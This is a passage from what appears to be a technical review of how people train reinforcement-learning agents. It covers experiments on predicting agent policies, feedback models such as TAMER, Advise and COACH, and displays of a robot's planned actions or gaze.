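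*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw reward bars found the explanations significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps. The group that saw both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people call up an explanation when they want one. This seems sensible for trainers too, since they have to give feedback as well as read the display.

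People can thus describe an agent's aims well and still predict its actions poorly. Trainers give feedback on actions, so prediction is the more relevant measure for them, but this experiment found the least benefit there.

### Choosing which states to see

In Qian and Unhelkar's interface, users could move a robot or change its surroundings and ask which action it would take. Each answer was one row of the state-action mapping. The researchers compared three ways of choosing 25 such rows. In the direct condition, an algorithm chose them all and showed them in runs of five consecutive steps. In the custom condition, the user chose them all. In the hybrid condition, the user could mix the two methods, with short quizzes along the way.

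Each of the 24 participants studied three simulated robots, one under each condition. A rescue robot put out fires, cleared debris and picked up patients, in that order of priority. A navigation robot headed for the nearest odd-numbered door, and a recycling robot picked items off a conveyor belt. Participants then answered 20 multiple-choice questions on each robot's next action, half about random states and half about states the researchers had picked.

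The average score was 75%. The recycling robot had about 80,000 states, so 25 rows covered about 0.03% of them, but many participants still learned its policy quickly because the policies followed simple rules. Someone who realises that the rescue robot puts out fires first, for example, can predict its behaviour in thousands of states. The navigation robot had only 400 states, but many people found it the hardest, partly because it sometimes drove backwards. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard a policy is to learn. Every group received some teaching, so nobody knows how many questions people could have answered from common sense.

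The differences between the conditions are less certain. For the recycling robot, the hybrid condition averaged 90% and the direct condition 68%, but only eight people in each condition studied this robot. Across all three robots, the effect of the teaching method on predictions was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and its effect on how people rated the experience was barely significant (p = 0.049). In the final survey, 92% rated the custom examples as important to their learning.

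Participants might well be right about this, because people often know what they are unsure of. One said the custom examples let them test ideas about the robot's priorities. But trainers will ask only about states they think of, and the algorithm's examples can include states they would never have considered.

### Demonstrations and tests

A different approach is to teach people the reasons for a robot's actions and let them work out what it will do. Lee, Simmons and Admoni did this with selected demonstrations in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024). In one of their tasks, a delivery robot loses one point for every move and three for crossing mud. People know that moves and mud affect the score, but not by how much.

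Each demonstration narrows down the possible answers. If the robot makes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud, crossing the mud must cost at least as much as two moves. If it then drives through mud where avoiding it would take four extra moves, the cost can be no more than four. The general rule is that the route shown must earn at least as much as any alternative:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{shown}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{other}}) \ge 0$$

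Here $\mathbf{w}$ lists the reward for each feature, such as mud or a move, and each $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ lists the discounted count of each feature along a route. In the first demonstration, the route shown has two more moves and one fewer patch of mud than the direct route. Without discounting, this gives $2w_{\text{move}} - w_{\text{mud}} \ge 0$. If $w_{\text{move}} = -1$, the reward for mud must be −2 or lower.

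The software keeps a large set of guesses about the learner's current beliefs. After a demonstration or a test answer, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit it. It then uses the weighted guesses to choose an example that would surprise the learner without being too difficult.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed data from 204, divided equally between three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they made a mistake. The third took the same tests, and anyone who made a mistake got an extra demonstration and then more tests until they answered correctly. The typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups. Everyone learned the delivery task and a harder one in which a robot could ride a skateboard. They then drew the route they expected the robot to take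 in six new layouts of each task.

The researchers scored these routes by regret, the reward lost by taking the person's route instead of the best one. Unlike a count of correct predictions, regret penalizes a small detour less than a serious mistake.

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and right answers | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra teaching after mistakes | 0.24 |

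The full method significantly reduced regret, by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

People did not notice the improvement. The three groups gave similar ratings when asked whether they now understood the robot's strategy (p = 0.41), so a designer could not have used these ratings to pick the best method. The ratings did reflect that the skateboard task was harder. In that task, people who took tests without the extra teaching found the method less usable than people who took no tests did, even though their average regret overall was lower. Some of them asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

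Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to improve the tests themselves. Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to find the mistake, which seems to help them remember the method. Narayan applied the idea to the skateboard task and a version of the delivery task, using common wrong answers from Lee and colleagues' participants. One group explained the mistake in a wrong route and corrected it. A second group predicted routes and explained their reasoning, and a control group only predicted them.

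Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day to a day and a half later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the control group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better memory for the policy, but no difference between the groups was significant, and each group had only 8 to 12 people at the second test. Fifteen of the 25 people who wrote explanations reasoned mainly about costs and rewards. They generally made better predictions than those who copied earlier routes or restated the task, though they may simply have been better at this kind of problem.

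### From a finished policy to one in training

None of these prediction experiments shows that people who understand a finished policy will train a changing one better. The robots and game agents had fixed policies during the tests, and no participant's answer changed what an agent learned. To find out whether better understanding improves training, researchers have to let people train agents with and without a display and compare the results.

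There are good reasons to doubt that the benefits would fully carry over. People need time to learn a robot's policy. Lee and colleagues' participants typically needed 11 demonstrations and tests for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot, but a learning agent may change its policy after every piece of feedback. Half-trained policies are also less orderly. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the robot always takes the best route for its rewards, but an agent in training may avoid mud because it happened to try a route around it first. A person who looked for a reason would draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent had learned. Similarly, a simple rule such as "fires first" would not help someone predict the classroom robot's separate mistakes on "foot" and "eye".

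On the other hand, a trainer may not need to predict the whole policy. Someone looking at the arrows on the four-square lake can see that the one in C points the wrong way without being able to recall the other three. That person would score low on a prediction exam without the display but could still correct the mistake. Narayan's wrong-route exercise comes closest to this task, because people had to find a bad action and replace it. However, they corrected the route to match the robot's finished policy, which is the thing a trainer would be correcting to match the task.

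## How an informed trainer's feedback changes learning

A trainer who can see an agent's policy may notice more of its mistakes. They may also give different feedback on the same action, because people judge an action partly by what they expect of the agent. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a virtual dog.

### One step, three reactions

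The researchers recruited people online to train the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. They told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green. An alright dog went around it but took longer than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided it.

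After every step, participants moved a slider whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for "do nothing".

Each dog made the trip three times. The researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance, so the feedback had no effect on it. On the first two trips, one group saw a bad dog, another an alright dog and the third a good dog. On the third trip, every dog behaved like an alright one. The table shows the feedback on the first step of that trip, a step that was the same for everyone.

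| First two trips | Third trip | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched the dog walk through the green tended to praise the step, while the other two groups tended to criticise it. The first group differed significantly from both others (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Individuals varied a lot. The first group's mean was far below its median, so some members must have criticised the step quite strongly.

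This kind of feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it varies with the agent's current behaviour. Earlier studies had found that trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves, which suggested policy dependence, but those trainers may have been tired. Tiredness would not explain why one group praised a step that the others criticised.

### Why a display could strengthen the effect

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

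$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

A detour has a positive advantage for a dog that usually walks through the green, but a negative one for a dog that usually takes the best route. Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback similarly, praising a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticising it once the animal can do better.

The model fits the dog experiment only roughly. An action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, so the people who saw three alright trips should have left the slider near the middle. Instead, they gave the lowest average feedback of the three groups. They may have been comparing the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past behaviour.

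MacGlashan and colleagues note that, to give exact advantages, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner and observe its policy. A policy display would give trainers a better estimate of the policy than the agent's actions do, so their feedback could depend more closely on the policy. This is an inference, since nobody in the dog experiment had a display.

The four-square lake from earlier shows why the difference could matter. Suppose the agent in A goes down or right with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going right leads through B and D to the treasure and is worth 0.81. Going down leads to C, where the agent turns back up to A, so it is worth only about 0.55 and has an advantage of about −0.13. If someone corrects the arrow in C, going down is also worth 0.81, and its advantage rises to zero. A trainer who sees only the step from A can't tell which case applies.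 With an arrow map, they could see that C is the problem and might correct C instead of criticising the step.

A display could also have the opposite effect, because someone looking at a map of arrows may mark each one right or wrong regardless of how much the agent has improved. Whether either kind of feedback helps depends on how the agent's learning rule treats it.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's mark

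Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, the framework behind the classroom robot's learning rule. A TAMER agent learns to predict the mark that the trainer would give each action, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the agent keeps its predictions in a table, each mark $h$ changes one entry:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,h - \hat{H}(s,a)\,]$$

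Here $\hat{H}(s,a)$ is the predicted mark and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a mark of 1 raises a prediction of 0.2 to 0.6. If the trainer gives no mark, the prediction stays the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Knox and Stone left future rewards out of the rule because they assume the trainer has already considered an action's consequences. The agent can therefore treat the feedback as a judgment of the action itself, which makes learning much simpler but relies on the trainer's foresight.

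Knox and Stone do not prove that TAMER converges, but they state when its policy would match the trainer's wishes. The predictions need not be accurate, as long as they put the actions in the same order as the trainer's marks:

$$\hat{H}(s,a_1) > \hat{H}(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

If the trainer always gives the same mark to the same action, each new mark shrinks the error in the table by a fixed fraction, and the agent eventually ranks the actions it keeps trying in the right order. But a greedy agent tries something new only when criticism lowers its current choice below another action in the table. If the trainer praises a mediocre action early, the agent may never discover a better one. Knox and Stone say that the agent needs another way to explore if there are actions the trainer doesn't know about.

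TAMER learned quickly with real trainers. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. One earlier method that also learned values for its moves needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first hundred games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve their agent further.

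Knox and Stone also suspected that the trainer's marks were a "moving target", since people probably expect more from an agent as it improves. They therefore recommended learning methods that can adapt when the marks change. The dog experiment later supported their suspicion.

### Advise: counting imperfect labels

Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treats each mark as a label that says whether an action is right or wrong. It assumes that the trainer knows the right answer but that some labels come out wrong, for example because the trainer presses the wrong button. If $C$ is the share of labels that are accurate and $d$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

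$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

The formula starts from even odds, and each "right" label multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$. With $C = 0.8$, one "right" label makes the odds 4 to 1 and two make them 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A "wrong" label divides the odds by the same factor, so one label of each kind leaves them unchanged.

A trainer's accuracy affects how many labels the agent needs. Suppose an action is right, and the agent collects labels until it is at least 94% sure. Each label adds 1 to $d$ with probability $C$ and subtracts 1 otherwise, so $d$ grows by $2C - 1$ per label on average. Reaching the required $d$ therefore takes an average of $d/(2C-1)$ labels.

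| Label accuracy | Value of $d$ needed | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (as in the vocabulary game) | 2 | 2.6 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.74 (as in the grammar game) | 3 | 6.3 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 35 |

A display that raised a trainer's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 would cut the number of labels needed by about 90%. Whether a display could improve accuracy that much depends on why the trainer makes mistakes. It might help someone who cannot tell why a cooking robot has picked up a spoon, but it would not help a child who makes mistakes because they don't know French.

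A display could also make feedback less accurate by Advise's definition, under which an action is right only if it is the best one. A trainer who praises a mediocre action because it is an improvement is giving an inaccurate label, even if the praise is sensible. Advise also counts old and new labels equally, so a trainer who calls an action "right" four times early in training has to call it "wrong" four times later to return it to even odds. A display that makes feedback more policy-dependent could therefore slow learning with Advise.

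An Advise agent normally learns from both the task's own reward and its trainer. It multiplies the probabilities from the two sources and rescales them to add up to 1. If the classroom robot worked this way, its own experience might give "la main" a 50% chance of being right for "foot" and each of the other two answers 25%. A child whose labels are 80% accurate then marks "la main" wrong. Only one answer can be right, so Griffith and colleagues' version for such cases also counts this label in favour of the other two, making each four times as likely relative to "la main" as before. The new probabilities are 20% for "la main" and 40% for each of the others.

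Griffith and colleagues state that the labels will eventually be enough to identify the best policy if the trainer keeps giving them, even if only occasionally, and label accuracy is not exactly 0.5. A trainer who is usually wrong is still informative because the agent can learn to do the opposite, but only if it knows that the trainer is usually wrong, since it needs a value of $C$ to interpret the labels.

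An agent can learn poorly if it assumes the wrong value of $C$. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated trainers in a small Pac-Man game. An agent that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 learned poorly when the trainer's true accuracy was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while an agent that estimated the accuracy as it learned did well in all three cases. When the true accuracy was 0.8, the agent that assumed 0.8 did best. If a display changes a trainer's accuracy, a value of $C$ measured without the display may no longer be right.

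### COACH: following the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for policy-dependent feedback. The agent has a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$, which might be the entries of a table or the weights of a neural network. After each mark $f$, it changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{f}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)$$

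The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the other way. Dividing by $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ stops the agent from favouring an action merely because it takes that action often.

This is a form of policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy in small uphill steps. Ordinary versions have to estimate how good each action was, and COACH uses the trainer's mark instead. MacGlashan and colleagues say that it converges if the marks satisfy this condition on average:

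$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s)$$

Here $v(s)$ can be any number that does not depend on the action. The advantage satisfies the condition with $v(s) = V^{\pi}(s)$, and so does the action value with $v(s) = 0$.

The condition allows trainers to make some errors. A trainer who underestimates the agent, and is therefore too generous with every action in a state, does no harm on average. But the trainer needs to know how much better one action is than another, which can depend on what the agent does next. In the lake example, the difference between going down and going right from A depended on the arrow in C. A display therefore probably helps COACH most by showing the trainer what the agent will do in later states.

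Even with ideal feedback, COACH finds only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, so a much better policy may exist. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) also found a problem with discounting. When a task discounts later rewards, the policy gradient should give less weight to later steps, but the original COACH gives the tenth step of an episode as much weight as the first. If the trainer gives each action's immediate reward as feedback, the agent behaves as if the discount factor were 1. It might wait five steps for a reward of 1.2 instead of taking a reward of 1 now, although with a discount factor of 0.9 the later reward is worth only 0.71.

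Shah and colleagues therefore propose E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. They prove that it converges when the trainer consistently gives any of three kinds of feedback:

- **Reward feedback** is the immediate reward for the action.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer wants and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Advantage feedback** is the action's advantage under the current policy.

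Policy feedback is probably closest to what a person would give while checking arrows on a map. An agent that always matches the trainer's policy earns 1 at every step, and any mismatch lowers the total, so the policy that earns the most feedback is the one the trainer wants. The proof of this case assumes that E-COACH gets close to an optimal policy for the feedback, but the general result guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot where learning can stall. None of the three proofs covers a trainer who switches kinds of feedback partway through.

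### When praise fades

A hypothetical agent can take two actions in a state, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. If it takes the good action with probability $p$, its average value is also $p$, so the good action's advantage over that average is $1 - p$. As $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.1. A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage will therefore praise the good action less as the agent learns it.

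COACH is designed for this kind of feedback. Suppose its policy has one adjustable number, which the softmax rule turns into the probability $p$ of the good action, and the learning rate is 1. When $p$ is 0.2, a mark of 0.8 raises it to about 0.32. When $p$ is 0.9, a mark of 0.1 raises it only to about 0.901, so faint praise still makes the good action slightly more likely.

The same marks can lead TAMER to choose a worse action. Suppose there is a third action worth 0.5, which the agent rarely takes. While $p$ is 0.2, this mediocre action has an advantage of 0.3, so a trainer who sees it will praise it a little. Suppose TAMER has learned from these early marks and predicts 0.8 for the good action and 0.3 for the mediocre one. The trainer then starts to give the good action only 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for the good action falls to 0.45 after one mark and about 0.28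 after two. The agent then switches to the mediocre action, because its prediction is now higher, even though every mark for the good action was positive. The trainer would then criticise the mediocre action, and the agent would switch back.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach a version of TAMER to keep the robot still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the reward TAMER predicted for staying still.

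The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced the rewards as the robot improved. The comparison therefore shows that COACH suits this style of training, but not that an untrained person would do as well.

The same problem could arise with a display. A trainer who sees the arrow in a square change to the correct direction might stop praising that action, or praise it only faintly. Stopping is harmless because neither TAMER nor COACH changes the policy without feedback. Faint praise is risky with TAMER, so a designer who combines TAMER with a display could offer a single "right" button that always gives praise of the same strength.

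### Choosing which state to judge

Feedback also has to reach the states where the policy is wrong. If the classroom robot has two wrong answers out of five and questions come up at random, each round has a 2 in 5 chance of showing an error, so the first error appears after 2.5 rounds on average. The other error then has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing in each round, so it takes another 5 rounds on average. If neither answer changes in the meantime, the trainer will see both errors after an average of 7.5 rounds.

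This hypothetical wait depends on whether the trainer has a display and whether they can choose the question:

| | Questions come up at random | Trainer chooses the question |
|---|---|---|
| **No display** | 7.5 rounds | 4 rounds |
| **Display** | 7.5 rounds | 2 rounds |

A display alone does not shorten the wait, because the questions still come up at random. Being able to choose the questions helps somewhat even without a display, because the child can go through them without repeating any. With both, the child can go straight to the two errors.

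These figures count only the rounds until both errors have appeared once, but an Advise agent needs several labels for each answer. If the labels are 80% accurate, it needs 3.3 of them on average to reach 94% confidence in a right answer. When each question comes up in one round out of five, collecting those labels takes about 17 rounds. If the labels are only 60% accurate, it takes 175 rounds, compared with 35 if the trainer can choose the question.

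Erskine and colleagues tested a related idea, letting the agent choose what to ask about. After each episode, their agent picked the actions it was least sure of and asked four simulated trainers of varying accuracy to label them. They compared this with asking about random actions from the same episode. On a version of FrozenLake with many safe routes, the two methods did about equally well. On the most restricted map, where the agent had to pass through certain squares, asking about uncertain actions raised the score for learning speed from 19.1 to 26.4. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent without feedback kept a virtual adult's blood sugar in the healthy range 61% of the time. Random questions raised this to 80%, and questions about uncertain actions raised it to 89%.

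Most of the improvement in the diabetes task came from having feedback at all, and choosing the questions well added a smaller gain. If an agent picks its questions by uncertainty, it may never query a wrong answer that it rates as certain. A trainer with a policy display could spot that error immediately, but could not check thousands of states by eye.

Letting the trainer choose which states to correct can cause problems when the agent's policy is a neural network. The policy-gradient argument behind COACH assumes that the agent visits states as often as its own policy leads to them, and a trainer who keeps returning to a few states changes those frequencies. A network uses the same weights for many states, so repeatedly correcting one state could make the policy worse in others, whereas a table stores separate numbers for each state. This is a reason to refresh the display after each correction.

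### Evidence from real trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated trainers. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested it with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man games on small boards and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. A learning agent then used their labels while playing 1,000 games, treating the labels as 70% accurate. Agents always learn to win eventually on these boards, so the researchers compared the average score over all 1,000 games, which is higher when the agent learns faster.

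| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the simulated teacher did no better than the people. It followed a single winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong, while people accepted several ways to win. A trainer with a display could make the same mistake by correcting every arrow that differs from the route they have in mind. On the four-square lake, going down from A is as good as going right once the arrow in C is correct, so changing the arrow in A would waste effort.

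The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues found that the agent learned faster if it treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told volunteers that silence would count as criticism. This may not apply elsewhere, because the actions in the videos were better than random, and even treating all of them as good worked better than treating all of them as bad. With a policy display, silence could be more informative, since someone who corrects two arrows may be satisfied with the rest. But the agent should count an untouched arrow as approved only if the trainer has looked at it.

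All the volunteers judged the same recorded games, and their labels did not change while the agent learned. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that an agent's progress could not affect its trainer's standards.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied continuous scores that 50 people in an earlier project had given to agents as the agents learned bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times, especially in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen think people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to pursue its goal. This drift is a problem for any method that tries to predict the scores directly, as TAMER does.

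They compared scores only within windows of about five seconds, assuming that a person's standards hardly change in that time. Each window contains ten clips, which gives 45 pairs. If the scores in a pair differ by less than 5% of the scale, the method treats the pair as a tie. Otherwise, it treats the clip with the higher score as preferred. The method uses these preferences to train a model of what the person wants, and the agent keeps learning from this model after the person has left.

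With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained this way did better in all three games than agents whose model predicted the raw scores. With feedback from all 50, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. A version that decided each pair by a vote among the 50 people's models did best in every game. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat a detailed reward that experts had designed.

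Removing the short windows made the agents worse, which supports the idea that trainers' standards drift. The mismatched scores alone would not prove this, because lapses of attention could also produce them. Nobody has shown that trainers' standards change in response to the agent's actual policy, and a trainer may become stricter just because time has passed. Displaying the policy might tie changes in standards more closely to real improvements in the policy. This would suit COACH, but it would not make the scores steadier for a method that predicts them directly.

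### When a display should speed up convergence

These results suggest that a display should help most when the policy is wrong in a few of many states, the trainer knows the right actions, and the interface lets the trainer judge any state they choose. If 2 of 1,000 equally likely states are wrong, a trainer who waits for them to come up will need 1,500 rounds on average to see both. A trainer with a good display could judge both in two rounds, plus the time needed to find them on the screen.

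A policy display should help when people misjudge actions because they cannot tell what the agent will do next. The gain is largest for trainers whose labels are only a little better than chance. Under Advise, raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about 32 labels per action, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 saves only one or two.

The learning rule has to fit the feedback that the display encourages. If trainers respond to improvement, COACH or E-COACH is a natural fit. With TAMER or Advise, designers should ask trainers to judge each action by a fixed standard, such as whether it is one of the best available. Otherwise, a better view of the policy could make the feedback less consistent and learning slower.

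There is little reason to expect a policy display to speed up convergence if the trainer cannot choose the state and already judges actions well, or if the policy changes faster than people can read the display. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that previewing the effect of each mark slightly reduced the steps people needed for successful training but did not raise their success rate.

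Faster convergence also does not always produce a better policy. COACH may reach a local optimum sooner. A child who firmly believes that "la main" means "foot" could use a display to find the row where the robot has the right answer and change it to the wrong one.

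## Showing the next action, the agent's uncertainty or its score during training

A display can also show a single fact while the agent trains, such as the agent's next action, uncertainty or score, rather than a map of the policy. Such displays are quick to read, and several research teams have tested them on people who were teaching an agent.

### Sophie looks before acting

One of these tests was also run in Sophie's kitchen, where trainers had used rewards to ask for future actions. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) drew on child development research and recommended gesture, gaze and hesitation as signals that a teacher would understand intuitively.

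They first gave trainers a proper way to guide Sophie. Trainers could now right-click an object to recommend it for the next action. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing the pair's 2008 article on these experiments, reports that Sophie learned the task in 39% fewer actions when people could give this guidance.

In the gaze experiment that followed, both groups could give guidance. For one group, Sophie turned to face an object before using it, and looked for longer when less certain. Thomaz's (2006) thesis, which has the same title as the earlier paper, measured uncertainty by the number of actions Sophie was choosing between. Compared with the group without gaze, people who saw it gave a smaller share of their guidance when there were three or fewer choices and a larger share when there were three or more, so their help went more often to the states where Sophie needed it. States with exactly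 three choices counted in both categories.

Gaze may not be the only cause of this. Sophie's pauses were longest in the uncertain states, so people had more time to click there. A version with the same pauses but no gaze would separate the two effects.

Later papers disagree about whether gaze also made Sophie learn faster. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, write that it sped up learning. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, write that it reduced redundant guidance but did not improve learning any further. In the abstract, Thomaz credits transparency in general with a benefit to learning, but in the thesis she presents the gaze result as an improvement in guidance. The 39% saving came from the guidance itself, so it is not evidence that gaze sped up learning.

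### A robot that announces its plan

Sophie's gaze revealed an action only a moment before the trainer would have seen it anyway. Seeing an action early lets the trainer stop it. Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, gave trainers this ability with a real robot arm. The arm had to finish a cocktail by pouring lemon juice and sugar into a bowl, without adding chocolate or pouring anything on the floor. The task had 648 states and seven actions.

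Twenty people trained the robot, 11 of whom had never interacted with one before. A touch screen highlighted the robot's planned action in pink and counted down the seconds until the robot carried it out. Everyone trained the robot for ten episodes in each of two modes, in random order:

- In Mode A, they had ten seconds to reject the planned action or choose a different one.
- In Mode B, they had five seconds to reject it. Once the robot had acted, they could mark the action as good or bad.

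Both modes also had an "I don't know" button. The table shows how many episodes the robot needed to reach 80% of the maximum reward. It excludes one person in Mode A and two in Mode B whose robots never reached that level.

| | Mode A | Mode B | No human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to reach 80% | 5 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Median time for ten episodes | 1,041 seconds | 1,668 seconds | – |

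The large difference between 5 episodes and 111 measures the effect of human input as a whole, not of the display alone, because the figure of 111 comes from 50 simulated runs in which the robot learned without people. Comparing the two modes doesn't isolate the display's effect either, because both showed the planned action and differed only in how people could respond. Mode A took significantly fewer minutes (p < 0.001) but not significantly fewer episodes (p = 0.19).

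Koert and colleagues' simulated trainers give a rough idea of what the display contributed. A program that always suggested correct actions made learning up to ten times faster. It didn't use the display, so much of the benefit must come from the suggestions themselves. But trainers can reject an action only if they know about it in advance. A program that only rejected disastrous actions also sped up learning, which suggests that showing people the planned action is useful if they spot disasters as well as the program did. A direct test would need a group that could suggest actions without seeing the plan.

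The announcement also changed how people gave feedback. In Mode B, many rejected one proposal after another until the robot offered the action they wanted, then praised it. This helps explain why Mode B took longer. One participant marked correct actions as bad if the robot's first proposal had been wrong, and the robot they trained learned poorly. The participant was apparently judging the first proposal, but the robot applied the mark to the action it had just taken.

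In a second task, the same people helped the robot sort objects into two boxes. The right box depended on an object's weight, which the robot could sense but the people could not see. The objects also came in two colours, which did not matter. After seven episodes, the robot began to question some of the people's suggestions when these contradicted its action values, and to show the action it preferred instead. Only eight of the 20 people accepted all of these proposals, and six refused more than 60% of them. Participants could not tell from the preferred action alone whether to trust the robot. They said it should have given reasons, and that it would have helped to know whether it could sense weight or colour.

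### Showing a teacher what the robot expects

A teacher who gives demonstrations may not see any of the robot's policy. Huang and colleagues (2019) had the robot indicate its estimate of what the teacher should do next. They compared teaching with and without this signal, so their study is a much cleaner test of seeing the next action than Koert and colleagues' experiment. However, its teachers gave demonstrations instead of evaluative feedback.

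They recruited 87 people online to teach an animated character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in the inner of two rings belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. When the teacher clicked on an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted, and the object then went into the correct bin. The character's movement in each demonstration therefore revealed one row of its state-action mapping.

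To make its prediction, the character weighs up many possible sorting rules:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{\theta} p(a \mid s,\theta)\, b(\theta)$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is its current belief in rule $\theta$, and $p(a \mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that a teacher following that rule would choose bin $a$ for object $s$.

Suppose a simpler character considers only two rules for the outer ring. It gives "nearest bin" a probability of 0.9 and "same shape" 0.1, and assumes teachers follow their rule 95% of the time. For an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3, it gives bin 1 a probability of about 0.86 and moves there. The teacher sees the mistake, and the object goes into bin 3. The probability of "same shape" then rises from 0.1 to about 0.81. An example from the inner ring would have left this probability unchanged, so the teacher can tell from the wrong prediction which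 kind of example to give.

The benefit depended on what the character assumed at the start:

| Starting assumption | Final accuracy when people saw predictions | Effect on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between rules | No different | Judged the character's knowledge more accurately |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | Higher | Gave more outer-ring examples |
| Could not take shape into account | Lower | Gave more examples, but realised it had not learned the outer-ring rule |

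Predictions therefore improved learning when examples could correct the character's mistaken belief. In the third case, no example could teach it the outer-ring rule, and the extra examples may have disturbed what it had learned about the inner ring. But the teachers did find out that it had failed.

Every trainer taught first without predictions and then with them, so practice could have helped them the second time. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain the results, though, because accuracy rose in only one of the three cases.

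Huang and colleagues then repeated the second case with a real robot and 17 students. This robot only turned its head towards the bin it expected, and the researchers did not tell the students why. Nine students worked out that the gaze showed what the robot believed, and they taught it better than they had without gaze. The others thought it was watching where the object came from or nodding to show it had understood, and their teaching did not improve. Almost nobody noticed that the robot also turned its head faster when it was more confident.

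### Listing the robot's options

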